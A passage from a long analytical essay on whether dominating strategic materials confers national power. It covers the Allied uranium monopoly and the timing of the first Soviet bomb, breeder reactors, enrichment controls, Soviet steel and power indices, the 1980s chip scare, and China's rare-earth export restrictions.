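| Output of countries already mining it | 97 percent | not given |
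| Large lower-grade deposits ready for early commercial use | 60 percent | Sweden |
| Large low-grade deposits usable in ten years or more, if cost did not matter | 35 percent | Russia and Argentina |

Groves thought Russian ore was "far inferior" and probably unusable "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". His judgement was commercially sound, but Stalin was willing to disregard the costs.

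### When would the Soviet Union have a bomb?

Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) together collect the main American and British forecasts.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | 1952 to 1955, with a normal peacetime effort |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | about 1951 |
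| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, more likely the latter |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | about 1951 |
| US intelligence | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps not before 1970 |
| CIA | July 1948 | probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

All of these forecasts put the first Soviet bomb too late. Gordin notes that the people with the most access to secrets tended to expect the longest wait. Groves knew about the ore monopoly, which most outsiders did not, and he had a low opinion of Soviet engineers. Many of the physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and thought them capable. Groves also listened to industrialists. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that an executive at Union Carbide, which ran the American gas-diffusion plant for enriching uranium,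 thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to build such a plant, and five for its porous barriers alone.

The physicists' forecasts were closer, but Gordin doubts that their reasoning was much better. Shortages of ore and industrial equipment did slow the Soviets, as Groves had expected. But nobody anticipated how far Stalin would go, stripping factories from occupied countries and starving civilian industry to get a bomb. The estimate of five years is also suspect, because people gave it in 1945 and were still giving it in 1948, when it meant a later date.

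The CIA's error came more directly from its estimate of Soviet uranium ore, which relied on pre-war geological surveys. Its analysts kept believing the estimate even when they had better evidence. In early 1947 an informant reported that a chemical plant at Bitterfeld in eastern Germany was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for that much calcium was to extract uranium metal, and it was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts decided that Soviet reserves could not support a project of that size, so the project must be going badly.

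On 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet nuclear test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. A month after the test, the agency's head of scientific intelligence complained of an "almost total failure" and blamed estimates that relied entirely on geological reasoning.

### Where the Soviet ore came from

*German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) reports that Kurchatov's laboratory had seven tons of uranium oxide in May 1945. Its first large supply came from Germany, which had taken about 1,200 tons of partly processed uranium from Belgium. American troops captured most of that, but Soviet physicists searched the Soviet zone for more. Two of them, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, learned that a company had stored uranium in a town called Neustadt. The zone had ten towns with that name, and they found more than 100 tons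 in the tenth one they searched. Altogether the search teams brought home about 300 tons of uranium oxide and other compounds.

The Soviets then took over mines in Central Europe, including the one at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia that had supplied the Curies. Zeman, in *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb*, describes the secret treaty of November 1945 that made the Soviet Union the only buyer of Czechoslovak ore, and suggests that Moscow may have copied the Trust's agreement with Belgium. Across the border in Saxony, Soviet geologists found the richest deposits in Europe. Groves's letter had suggested that new deposits might turn up in China, Manchuria or Portuguese West Africa, but had not mentioned Saxony.

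The Saxon mines produced only 17.2 tonnes of uranium in 1946, according to Wismut, the company that ran them. The campaign page *Wismut region, Germany* reports that they were producing more than 1,000 tonnes a year by 1950. Wismut's *State within the GDR state* puts the total by 1990 at 216,350 tonnes, more than any country except the Soviet Union, the United States and Canada had mined.

Soviet Central Asia had uranium too, but the deposits were scattered and low-grade. At first donkeys carried the ore along mountain paths. Medvedev writes that in 1947 workers processed 176,000 tonnes of ore to get almost 25 tonnes of metal, or about 7,000 tonnes of ore for each tonne of uranium. By 1950 the mining combine had 18,000 workers, 7,210 of them prisoners. No private company would have mined ore like this at the prices of the time.

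The shortage also led Kurchatov to make a plutonium bomb first, because it seemed to need less uranium. A reactor lowers the uranium-235 content only from 0.71 to 0.69 percent, so engineers could recover the used uranium and send it to the enrichment plant.

The plutonium reactor started in June 1948. Most of the uranium in its first load came from the captured German stocks and the mines in Czechoslovakia and Germany. The first plutonium concentrate was ready by February 1949, according to *The Soviet Nuclear Archipelago*, and the Soviets tested their bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August.

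### Did the ore policy delay the bomb?

The shortage of ore probably delayed the Soviet bomb somewhat. Gordin thinks the monopoly significantly hampered the project. Mellor (2021), in *Soviet uranium boosters*, writes that lack of uranium stalled the work in the first years after the war, "but not for long". Kurchatov believed the uranium found in Germany had saved a year, which suggests ore was holding the project back in 1945 and 1946.

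Even with plenty of ore, the Soviets would have needed a reactor and a reprocessing plant. Stalin ordered the plutonium complex in March 1946, and the reactor was ready 27 months later. It seems plausible that the ore shortage delayed the Soviet bomb by about a year. Nobody can measure the delay, but it was certainly far shorter than the ten or fifteen extra years Groves had suggested to the Senate.

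The Trust also doesn't account for the whole delay. The Soviet Union had barely explored its own deposits, because before the war its government saw little use for uranium and Stalin's police had arrested some of the young scientists in the field. Belgium probably would not have sold Congolese ore to Moscow in 1945 even without the Trust. Groves had even let the Soviets buy a small amount of uranium in the United States in 1943. He thought a refusal would reveal American interest in the metal, and he hoped to trace the shipment to their laboratory.

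The policy did secure ore for the American and British programmes, although the two allies were soon arguing over shares. In 1946 Britain proposed dividing the Trust's ore equally, according to State Department files. The policy may also have hurt Czechoslovakia. Zeman argues that Stalin's need for uranium from Jáchymov was one reason he bound the country more closely to the Soviet Union.

### The uranium shortage and the breeder reactor

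In 1948 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over from the Manhattan Project, began offering prospectors guaranteed prices and bonuses for new deposits. They found so much that within about ten years the commission was trying to limit its purchases. Uranium for bombs was no longer scarce, but by the 1960s planners were worried about fuel for power stations.

An ordinary reactor uses less than 1 percent of the energy in the uranium mined for it. A breeder reactor turns uranium-238 into plutonium faster than it burns its own fuel, so in principle it can get about 60 times as much energy from each tonne of uranium. Sorensen, in a history published by a company that develops thorium reactors, writes that American designers had favoured breeders since the 1940s because they thought nuclear fuel was rare.

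In the early 1970s the commission expected the United States to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000. A large reactor needs roughly 200 tonnes of natural uranium a year, so 1,000 of them would have used about 200,000 tonnes, about three times what all the world's reactors use now. President Nixon called the breeder reactor the country's best hope for cheap, clean energy and promised a working demonstration by 1980. France, Britain, West Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union also had breeder programmes.

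The price of uranium rose from about $7 a pound in 1973 to more than $40 in the late 1970s, partly because of a cartel of producers outside the United States and partly because utilities rushed to sign contracts. Westinghouse, which built reactors, had promised its customers tens of millions of pounds of uranium at around $10 a pound without buying it first, and announced in 1975 that it could not deliver.

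Far fewer reactors were built than expected. Electricity demand grew much more slowly after 1973, construction costs rose sharply, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 made new plants harder to build. American utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, and in 2000 the country had 104. High uranium prices had meanwhile led prospectors to explore northern Canada and Australia. The ore discovered at McArthur River in Saskatchewan in 1988 is around 100 times as rich as typical ore. By the early 1990s uranium cost less than $10 a pound. From 1993 to 2013 Russia also supplied about half of American reactors' needs by selling fuel diluted from 500 tonnes of bomb-grade uranium from old Soviet warheads, a source that nobody in 1970 could have counted as a reserve.

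Cheap uranium removed the case for breeders, but even expensive uranium might not have been enough. At $40 a pound, a year's uranium for a large reactor costs:

200 tonnes of uranium ≈ 520,000 pounds of uranium oxide, the form in which it is sold

520,000 × $40 = about $21 million

The reactor produces about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the uranium adds only about a quarter of a cent to the cost of each one. Breeders cost so much more to build that they would have lost money even if they had eliminated that expense. Congress stopped funding the American demonstration plant in 1983. France decided in 1997 to close its full-size breeder after years of faults, and Japan gave up on its breeder in 2016. Russia still runs two, and China and India are pursuing the technology.

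Utilities can also replace some of the ore with enrichment. To make one kilogram of reactor fuel with 4 percent uranium-235, a plant must start with:

natural uranium needed = (4 − w) / (0.711 − w) kilograms

Here w is the percentage of uranium-235 left in the waste. The plant needs 9.0 kilograms if w is 0.3 and 7.4 kilograms if w is 0.2. Lowering w to 0.2 saves 17 percent of the ore but takes about 24 percent more enrichment work, so it is worth doing when ore is expensive and enrichment is cheap.

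The forecast of a uranium shortage was wrong mainly because it assumed far too many reactors. It also did harm by giving governments a civilian reason to build reprocessing plants, which extract the plutonium that breeder reactors need but can also supply it for bombs. Britain still has about 140 tonnes of separated plutonium, which its government decided in January 2025 to put into a form suitable for permanent disposal.

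### Enrichment and reprocessing as the chokepoint

Uranium mining has been a poor guide to which countries have nuclear weapons. Kazakhstan mines about 40 percent of the world's uranium but has no nuclear weapons, having given up the Soviet warheads left on its land. Britain and France have nuclear weapons but mine no uranium. A bomb requires enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and few countries have the plants to make either.

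Suppliers therefore concentrated on controlling the plants that produce weapons material. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium it had separated from the fuel of a Canadian-supplied reactor. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed to restrict sales of sensitive equipment. The United States also pressed France to drop plans to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, and both sales collapsed.

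These controls sometimes failed. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had worked for a Dutch contractor, took home designs for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Pakistan was producing bomb-grade uranium by the mid-1980s. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. North Korea made its first bomb, tested in 2006, with plutonium from reprocessed reactor fuel. Libya bought centrifuge parts and uranium, but had not enriched a useful amount when it gave up the programme in 2003.

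Libya's failure is good evidence that the technology was the difficult part. So is the effort that governments still put into stopping enrichment: in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. But the controls can explain only part of why there are just nine nuclear-armed countries. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan can all enrich uranium and have chosen not to build bombs, because of treaties, domestic politics and American protection. (Some people who want governments to control AI chips cite nuclear controls as a model.)

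### Russia's share

The United States supplied nearly all the enriched uranium for reactors outside the communist countries until the early 1970s. In 1974 it stopped taking new orders because customers expecting a reactor boom had booked all its capacity. Buyers turned to the Soviet Union, and European governments built their own plants. The United States also kept using gas diffusion, which needs around 50 times as much electricity as centrifuges, until it closed its last diffusion plant in 2013.

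Russia's lead in centrifuges comes partly from Germans the Soviets took east after the war. According to Oleynikov, the physicist Max Steenbeck pioneered fast centrifuges there, and Gernot Zippe, recruited from a prison camp, ran the experiments. After his release in the 1950s, Zippe shared what he knew with Western researchers. The European company Urenco developed its machines from that work, and Khan took Urenco's technology to Pakistan.

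Russia now has about 44 percent of the world's enrichment capacity but mines only about 5 percent of the uranium. Urenco and the French company Orano together have just over 40 percent, and China has most of the rest. Clayton and colleagues propose that even a small rival supplier weakens a monopolist, and by that standard Russia has much less than full control. Western buyers would also have warning before a cut-off affected them, because reactors refuel only every year or two and utilities hold stocks.

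Russia supplied about 27 percent of the enriched uranium that American reactors bought in 2023. In May 2024 Congress banned these imports but allowed waivers until the end of 2027, and that November Russia announced its own export restrictions, also with exceptions. The price of enrichment roughly tripled between early 2022 and the end of 2024, yet American reactors kept running. In January 2026 the US government awarded $2.7 billion to three companies to expand enrichment at home.

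Russia has had more leverage over the fuel for some new reactor designs, which need uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it was the only commercial supplier. TerraPower, an American company, had planned to buy its first load from Russia, and that December it said its reactor in Wyoming would open at least two years late.

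## Did leading in steel or memory chips make a country the strongest?

When the Soviet Union broke up, it had been the world's largest oil producer for most of two decades and had also made the most steel. In his *Speech before Meeting of Voters in the Stalin Electoral District* of 9 February 1946, Joseph Stalin set annual production targets of 50 million tons of pig iron, 60 million of steel, 500 million of coal and 60 million of oil. He said that reaching them would leave the country "insured against all contingencies", though it might take three more five-year plans or longer.

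### Soviet steel

Soviet mills made about 12 million tons of steel in 1945, so Stalin's steel target was five times as much, roughly what American mills produced in 1946. His timetable for output was about right. Soviet mills reached the steel target in 1959, and Soviet industry had met all four targets by 1961.

| Year | Soviet steel output, million tonnes | American steel output, million tonnes |
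|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 27 | 88 |
| 1960 | 65 | 90 |
| 1970 | 116 | 119 |
| 1974 | 136 | 132 |
| 1980 | 148 | 102 |
| 1988 | 163 | 91 |

The Soviet Union first overtook the United States in steel production in 1971, fell behind in the boom of 1973, and then stayed ahead until it broke up. In 1980 it made 46 percent more steel than the United States, but its economy was only about 40 percent as large, according to estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison.

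Soviet industry needed so much steel partly because it used steel wastefully. Planners set many targets in tons, which rewarded factories for making things heavy. Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, complained in 1959 that this led factories to make the heaviest chandeliers they could. American manufacturers were meanwhile replacing steel with aluminium and plastics, and importing some of the steel they still used.

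Stalin promised security, and no foreign army invaded the Soviet Union again, but nuclear weapons explain that better than steel does. According to Time's 1946 report on the speech, *Russia Looking Outward*, he promised that Soviet scientists would surpass foreign ones but did not mention the atomic bomb. They tested one in 1949, ten years before the mills reached his target. The country eventually collapsed from within, which its steel production did not prevent.

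### Counting steel as power

Political scientists built the same idea into their most widely used measure of national power, the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). The Correlates of War Project, an academic effort to collect data on wars since 1816, publishes the index. Its six components are total population, urban population, military personnel, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel output.

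Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) sets out the calculation. For each component, the researchers add up the figures for every country and work out each country's share of the total. They then average a country's six shares, giving each the same weight:

CINC = (sum of the country's six shares) / 6

A country with shares of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.076 scores the average, 0.186 / 6, or 0.031. A country with a share of 1 in all six would score 1.

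The index ranks Britain first for most of the nineteenth century and the United States first for most of the seventy years after that. It ranks the Soviet Union first from the early 1970s until shortly before its collapse. China has ranked first since the mid-1990s, when its economy was about a tenth the size of America's at market exchange rates.

Much of China's lead over the United States in the index comes from steel. In 2022 Chinese mills made about 1,018 million of the world's 1,888 million tonnes, a share of 0.54, and American mills made about 81 million, a share of 0.04. Because the index averages six components, steel alone gives China a lead of 0.083, which is more than the total score of almost every country. The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, which extends the data to 2022, still uses the same six components.

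The project never claimed that the index would predict winners. Its handbook distinguishes power, the ability to exercise and resist influence, from the material capabilities that contribute to it, and says the index was meant to capture what scholars agreed were the main capabilities. It leaves out political institutions and the competence of leaders. It also had to use measures that meant roughly the same thing in 1816 as today, which favours steel over software. These choices make sense for historical research, but they make CINC a poor guide to which country is strongest now. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* points out that the American navy still sailed through disputed parts of the South China Sea more than a decade after China had supposedly caught up.

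### Gross and net power

The political scientist Michael Beckley argues that CINC and gross domestic product (GDP) mislead because they count what a country has without subtracting what it needs to feed, police and protect its own people. In his book *Unrivaled* (2018), he compares this to reading only one side of a balance sheet, according to ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*. A poor country with a billion people may have a huge economy but little left after meeting those needs.

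Few countries have good records of those costs for the past two centuries, so Beckley uses a simple proxy:

net power = GDP × GDP per person

With Maddison's figures for 1980, in billions of 1990 dollars for GDP and dollars for GDP per person:

United States: 4,231 × 18,577 = 78.6 million

Soviet Union: 1,709 × 6,427 = 11.0 million

On this measure the Soviet Union had 14 percent of America's power in 1980, when CINC had it in front.

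Beckley tested his proxy for net resources on four long rivalries in which one side had more gross resources and the other had more net resources: Britain and China from 1839, Japan and China from 1874, Germany and Russia from 1891, and the United States and the Soviet Union after 1945. The side with more net resources came out ahead each time. Across the wars and lesser disputes of the past two centuries, the proxy also predicted the winner somewhat more often than CINC or GDP alone.

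Multiplying GDP by GDP per person is still a crude measure of power. Because GDP is population times income per person, the formula counts population once and income twice, and nothing in the theory justifies that weighting. A score of 14 percent also makes it hard to explain why the United States worried for forty years about the Soviet Union, which matched its nuclear arsenal and controlled half of Europe. The proxy seems better at explaining which side could keep going longer than at measuring what either could do in a given year. Lind (2024) finds that scholars still disagree about how to measure power and how much of it a great power needs.

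### Crude oil for the next century

By the 1980s Americans worried more about Japanese chips than about Soviet steel. Jerry Sanders, who ran the American chipmaker AMD, called semiconductors the crude oil of the 1980s. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1987), which advises the Pentagon, wrote that chips had aptly been called "twenty-first century crude oil".

The task force had studied the question for about ten months and heard from some 50 experts. It reasoned that American forces relied on better technology to beat larger armies, and that this advantage came mainly from electronics, which needed the best chips. It argued that a country could stay ahead in chips only by making them cheaply in enormous numbers. To sell that many, it had to win the civilian market, since the Pentagon bought less than 10 percent of the world's chips by value. The United States was losing that market,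 so the task force expected it to lose its lead in technology too.

The American share of world chip sales had fallen from nearly 60 percent in 1975 to an estimated 45 percent or less in 1986, while Japan's had risen from 20 percent to slightly over 45. In dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold the data a computer is working on, the American share had dropped from almost 100 percent to less than 5 percent. These figures cover only companies that sold chips to others, so they leave out firms such as IBM that made chips for their own use. The task force expected American firms to lose ground in other chips too, because makers of processors learned their methods from making memory chips. It thought they might very soon be competitive only in small, specialised markets.

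The task force also forecast that in wartime the United States might not be able to get foreign chips its weapons needed. It saw no great problem in buying from abroad as long as Americans could replace the supply in time. Japan never withheld chips, so the forecast has not been tested.

### What happened to memory

Japan's share of the DRAM market peaked at close to 80 percent in the late 1980s. In 1986 the American and Japanese governments agreed to stop Japanese firms from selling chips too cheaply. Prices rose, which hurt American computer makers and helped new competitors. The task force had mentioned in passing that Korea was "a growing factor". Samsung became the largest DRAM maker in 1992, and South Korean firms had overtaken the Japanese by the end of the 1990s. One common explanation is that Japanese companies kept making very durable memory for mainframes while the Koreans made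 cheaper chips for personal computers. Elpida, which combined the memory businesses of NEC and Hitachi, went bankrupt in 2012, and the American firm Micron bought it.

American firms recovered in microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs. Intel gave up DRAM in 1985 and concentrated on them. The historian Lécuyer finds that it standardised its factories and matched Japanese manufacturing by the early 1990s. Most personal computers ran on an Intel processor and Microsoft software, and those two firms took much of the profit, while memory became a commodity that any computer maker could buy. The United States regained the largest share of world chip sales in 1993. By 2019 it had about half and Japan about a tenth.

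The task force was wrong that the rest of the industry would follow memory. It was closer to the truth about factories. The American share of the world's chip-making capacity fell from 37 percent in 1990 to about 10 percent in 2022, and the most advanced plants are now in Taiwan. The task force assumed that whoever lost the factories would also fall behind in design. But TSMC, founded in Taiwan the month the report came out, made chips to other companies' designs, so American firms could lead in design without owning a factory.

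Congress acted on the warning. From 1988 the government paid about $100 million a year towards Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers much like the institute the task force had proposed. A critic in the Los Angeles Times' *Breaking the Grip of High-Tech Imports* accepted the danger but thought the Pentagon was the wrong body to direct the response. Sematech probably helped the makers of chip equipment, who had also been losing ground to Japan. But it can't explain much of the recovery, which came mostly from microprocessor design and software, areas Sematech didn't work on. American firms never regained most of the memory market.

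The forecast that memory would make Japan the strongest country looks even weaker. Japan's chip sales were only about 1 percent of its GDP even at their peak in the mid-1990s, so any large effect had to come through other industries. Japan's growth collapsed in the 1990s after a crash in share and land prices, while its firms were still among the leaders in memory. South Korea is a better test, since it has led the world in memory for more than 25 years. It has become rich, and memory is one of its main exports, but few people count it among the great powers.

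### Machine tools, rayon and software

Memory chips were one of many technologies that American officials, academics and industry groups listed as critical in the late 1980s and early 1990s. They published dozens of such lists, most of them prompted by Japan. Ding and Dafoe later applied their own formula to these lists to find assets that had been wrongly included or left out.

Researchers found that officials often drew categories too widely. In 1986 the Commerce Department announced a $2.6 billion trade deficit in high technology. It had counted everything sold by industries it classed as high-tech, including scales and cash registers. Counting high-tech products instead turned a deficit of $17 billion for 1985 to 1988 into a surplus of $3.5 billion.

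Machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal parts, are the clearest false alarm. In 1986 the United States persuaded Japan and other countries to limit their exports of these machines for five years, arguing that its defence industry depended on them. But most kinds were standard models that many countries made. New suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain would have reduced the dependence on Japan, but the limits held them back. Ding and Dafoe think officials should have focused on the few specialised types that Japan did dominate, such as grinders for ceramics.

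Officials also overlooked the rayon used in American missiles and rockets. In November 1988 its only producer, a clothing-fibre company called Avtex, announced that foreign competition was forcing it to close. Engineers could have approved another source or adapted another fibre, but not before the existing rayon ran out. The government eventually made a deal to keep the plant open. Rayon was missing from the lists because their compilers looked for technologies that made weapons better and seldom considered which supplies could stop.

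Software was on the Pentagon's list, but the military neglected what Ding and Dafoe consider its main strategic value, that every weapon could share it. Weapons programmers used some 400 programming languages and variants. The Pentagon tried to replace them with a single language, Ada, but gave the office in charge no more than $7 million a year, and the air force sent no one to a conference on common standards. Ada also cut military programmers off from commercial software, which was improving faster.

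The lists got some things right. Officials protected supercomputers more firmly than steel because supercomputer makers learned many lessons from each generation that they could use in the next, while steelmaking had become standardised and easy to copy. By 1993 American firms had 85 percent of the European public-sector market for supercomputers.

Ding and Dafoe chose their examples with hindsight and judged them by their own theory, so the case study can't show that a government using the formula in 1986 would have done better. They acknowledge that Japan's economic troubles removed the long-term danger in machine tools anyway. Good evidence supports their more modest point that the people who compiled the lists judged how useful a technology was and rarely considered whether it needed government help. One official panel of 13 people, set up in 1990 to say what counted as a critical technology,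 gave no criteria.

### Ding's diffusion theory

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that governments have been competing for the wrong thing. The usual account, leading-sector theory, holds that a country rises by dominating the most important new industry and collecting the profits. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary, that great powers rose through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

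Ding thinks that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, matter more. Almost every industry can use them, and their effect depends on how widely firms adopt them. Adoption is slow because people have to invent complementary machines, rearrange factories and train workers. Ding and Dafoe note that electric power spread through manufacturing only after the steam turbine, which came about a decade after the dynamo. The country with enough ordinary engineers and technicians to use the technology throughout its economy therefore gains most, even if another country invented it or produces the most of it.

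He tests this on three industrial revolutions, and in a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a European think tank, he names the industries that the usual account picks out in each:

| Period | Leading industry | What Ding thinks mattered more |
|---|---|---|
| Britain from the late eighteenth century | cotton textiles | the spread of iron machinery |
| Germany and the United States from about 1870 | chemicals, which Germany led | American use of machine tools and interchangeable parts |
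| Japan and the United States from about 1970 | cars and consumer electronics, in which Japan excelled | the spread of computers through the American economy |

The theory fits the history of memory chips well. American companies could computerise with Japanese and Korean memory, and cheap imports made that easier. A policy that raised memory prices to save American memory makers slowed down the users of memory, who made up a far larger part of the economy.

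Some of the evidence also fits the older theory. Its supporters could argue that Japan led in the wrong sector, and that the United States won because it dominated processors and software. The German case is better for Ding, because Germany did dominate chemicals, but the United States also had far more people, land and oil. Three cases are too few to separate the explanations cleanly when the countries differed in so many ways.

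The theory is also difficult to use for forecasting. Drezner (2025), reviewing *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, describes Ding's crucial test as whether a country's institutions are flexible enough to spread innovations across most sectors. Such flexibility is easier to recognise in a country that has already succeeded. Ding told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. But China now installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots, so the comparison depends a good deal on which technologies one counts.

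The theory also concerns effects over decades. A country that spreads computers widely through its economy can still be crippled for a year if someone cuts off its chips, and the Avtex affair shows how small the missing part can be. Ding's argument is a good reason to doubt power forecasts based on who produces the most of something, but it is much less useful for judging forecasts of what a cut-off would do.

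## How much power do rare earths give China?

The rayon that nearly ran out in 1988 was a minor product that American missiles required. Rare earths are similar, but on a much larger scale. They make up less than 1 percent of a car's value, according to the IEA, but some carmakers had to stop production in 2025 when China held up exports. Deng Xiaoping, then China's most powerful politician, reportedly said in 1992 that the Middle East had oil and China had rare earths. China restricted exports in 2010 and again in 2025, and other countries coped much better the first time.

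### From ore to magnet

Rare earths are 17 metals with very similar chemistry. Most are fairly common in the Earth's crust but seldom concentrated enough to be worth mining. By value, about 95 percent of them go into permanent magnets. The strongest common type combines neodymium, and usually praseodymium, with iron and boron. Makers often add a little dysprosium or terbium to keep the magnet strong when it gets hot, as it does in a car's motor. Dysprosium and terbium are heavy rare earths, which are scarcer than the light ones.

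Motors can use ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, but these make an electric car's motor about 30 percent heavier, according to *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025). Jet engines need yttrium, a rare earth, in the coatings that protect their parts from heat.

Miners crush and concentrate the ore. Refineries separate it into oxides of the individual elements, other plants turn the oxides into metals and alloys, and magnet makers press powdered alloy into shape and heat it until it fuses. China's share of world output rises along the chain. According to the IEA, in 2024 China mined 60 percent of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91 percent, and made 94 percent of the magnets produced this way. That last share was about 50 percent in 2005.

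Separation is the hardest part of refining. Refiners mix a solution of the metals with an oily solvent that takes up one element slightly more readily than its neighbour. Suppose each round multiplies the ratio of the wanted element to its neighbour by 1.5. If a refiner starts with equal amounts and wants 99.9 percent purity, the ratio has to reach 999 to 1:

1.5^n = 999, so n = ln 999 / ln 1.5 = about 17 rounds

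Real plants use hundreds of tanks because they separate many elements and must recover what each round leaves behind. According to the IEA, companies outside China lack the chemical data for running such a plant, among other knowledge.

### The embargo of 2010

One Californian mine, Mountain Pass, was the main source of rare earths until the mid-1980s. The Chinese government had promoted its own industry since 1975, and low wages and lax environmental rules also helped it grow. China's share of world mining rose from 27 percent in 1990 to 98 percent in 2009. Alfaro and colleagues found few official reports from before 2010 that treated this dominance as a danger.

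In July 2010 China cut its rare-earth export quota for the second half of the year by 72 percent. On 7 September a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coastguard boats near islands that both countries claim, and Japan detained the captain. Reports soon followed that China had stopped all rare-earth shipments to Japan, although Beijing never announced a ban. Japan released the captain later that month but did not give up the islands. China had also applied other kinds of pressure, so the effect of the reported embargo is uncertain.

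Prices rose everywhere. At their peak in 2011, terbium and europium cost about 10 times as much as in 2009, and cerium about 45 times as much. The price of oil had only quadrupled in the crisis of 1973. Many Japanese companies added to their stocks instead of using them, because they feared that supplies would stop. In March 2012 the United States, Japan and the European Union complained to the World Trade Organization. The Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements* (2013) describes several bills in Congress to support domestic mining, one of which the House passed in September 2013.

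Buyers and smugglers reacted faster than legislators. *China's Rare Earths Aren't as Rare as You Think*, an article on the pro-growth website Human Progress, explains that China could not police thousands of small miners, whose output left through neighbouring countries. Oil refineries temporarily used other catalysts, and magnet makers changed their alloys. In January 2011 General Motors applied to patent a way of coating magnet powder that needed at least 20 percent less dysprosium and terbium.

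New mines took longer. The Australian company Lynas began refining in Malaysia in 2013, and the American company Molycorp reopened Mountain Pass, but both produced less than planned. Human Progress says that prices quickly returned to their earlier level, while Alfaro and colleagues say they stayed high for about five years. China lost the trade case in 2014 and abolished its quotas in 2015, the same year Molycorp went bankrupt.

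Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market structure and economic sanctions*, chose this episode because it seemed to offer the best conditions for a sanction to work. China had almost the whole market, and Japan's industry needed the product. They conclude that Japan still adjusted well enough to avoid serious harm. In their view, the harm a sanction does depends on how buyers, sellers and middlemen can rearrange their trade, which market share does not measure. Gholz had argued something similar in a 2014 study for the Council on Foreign Relations, which Levi (2014), in *Does China Have a Rare Earth Weapon?*, summarized as showing that China had "far less leverage than many believe".

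### What the restrictions did to innovation abroad

Alfaro and colleagues tested whether the industries that depended most on rare earths responded with better technology. They first estimated how much of each of five rare earths every manufacturing industry needs, directly or through its suppliers. They then weighted each element by how hard it is to replace, from 0 if perfect substitutes exist to 100 if there are none:

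exposure of an industry = sum over the elements of (amount needed × difficulty of replacing it)

An industry that needs dysprosium for motors scores higher than one that uses rare earths of the same value in nickel batteries, because lithium batteries can replace nickel ones.

To measure innovation, they collected about 30,000 patents that mention rare earths. They had GPT-4 assign each patent to an industry and identify those that save or replace rare earths, or otherwise use them better. Then they compared more and less exposed industries in the same region before and after 2010, using data from 2002 to 2018. They controlled for each industry's total patents, subsidies and export demand.

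Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed (a typical gap between industries) had a 7.4 percent larger stock of such patents after 2010. Its exports also grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster, or just under 3 percent over eight years. The effects were strongest in Europe and Japan. In China, exposed industries showed no clear gain in patents or exports, and their productivity growth fell behind that of other industries.

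An industry could gain from losing access to a material it can hardly replace, because the difficulty of replacing it makes innovation more profitable. Suppose a motor costs $100 to make, including $1 of dysprosium. If the price of dysprosium rises tenfold and the maker cannot switch to another material, the motor costs $109, and a design that needs half as much dysprosium saves $5 instead of 50 cents. If the maker could easily switch, it would have little reason to redesign the motor. Alfaro and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between rare earths and labour is well below 1 in most industries.

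They also put these estimates into a model of world trade. If technology is held fixed in the model, the restrictions help China a great deal and do considerable damage elsewhere. If companies can innovate, almost all of the damage disappears.

The study compares industries with one another, so it doesn't show that any country as a whole came out ahead. The patent count is also broad. GPT-4 included a patent on golf-ball rubber made with a neodymium catalyst. But the timing supports the main finding, because exposed and unexposed industries had followed similar trends before 2010 and the surge in patents ended after China lifted the quotas in 2015. The study mostly measures improvements in how rare earths are used, and companies that needed less dysprosium per motor still bought most of it from Chinese refineries.

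### The licences of 2025

On 4 April 2025, in response to new American tariffs and chip restrictions, China began requiring a licence to export seven rare earths, most of them heavy, and the magnets that contain them. American imports of Chinese magnets fell to 46 tonnes in May, according to S&P Global, less than a tenth of the normal monthly amount. Carmakers in the United States, Europe and Japan ran short, and some cut production or briefly closed factories.

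In June the two governments agreed on a truce. The United States dropped a plan to keep out Chinese students and relaxed some controls on chip technology. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, judged in *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access* that the truce would probably be temporary, and it lasted about four months.

On 9 October China announced much broader rules. They covered five more elements, refining equipment and technology, and the work of Chinese experts on foreign projects. They also covered goods made abroad with even traces of Chinese rare earths, so a European company sending a part to Ukraine might have needed permission from Beijing (Teer 2026, *Dismantling China's Supply-Chain Weapon*, a report for the Council on Foreign Relations). The United States has long applied a similar rule to chips.

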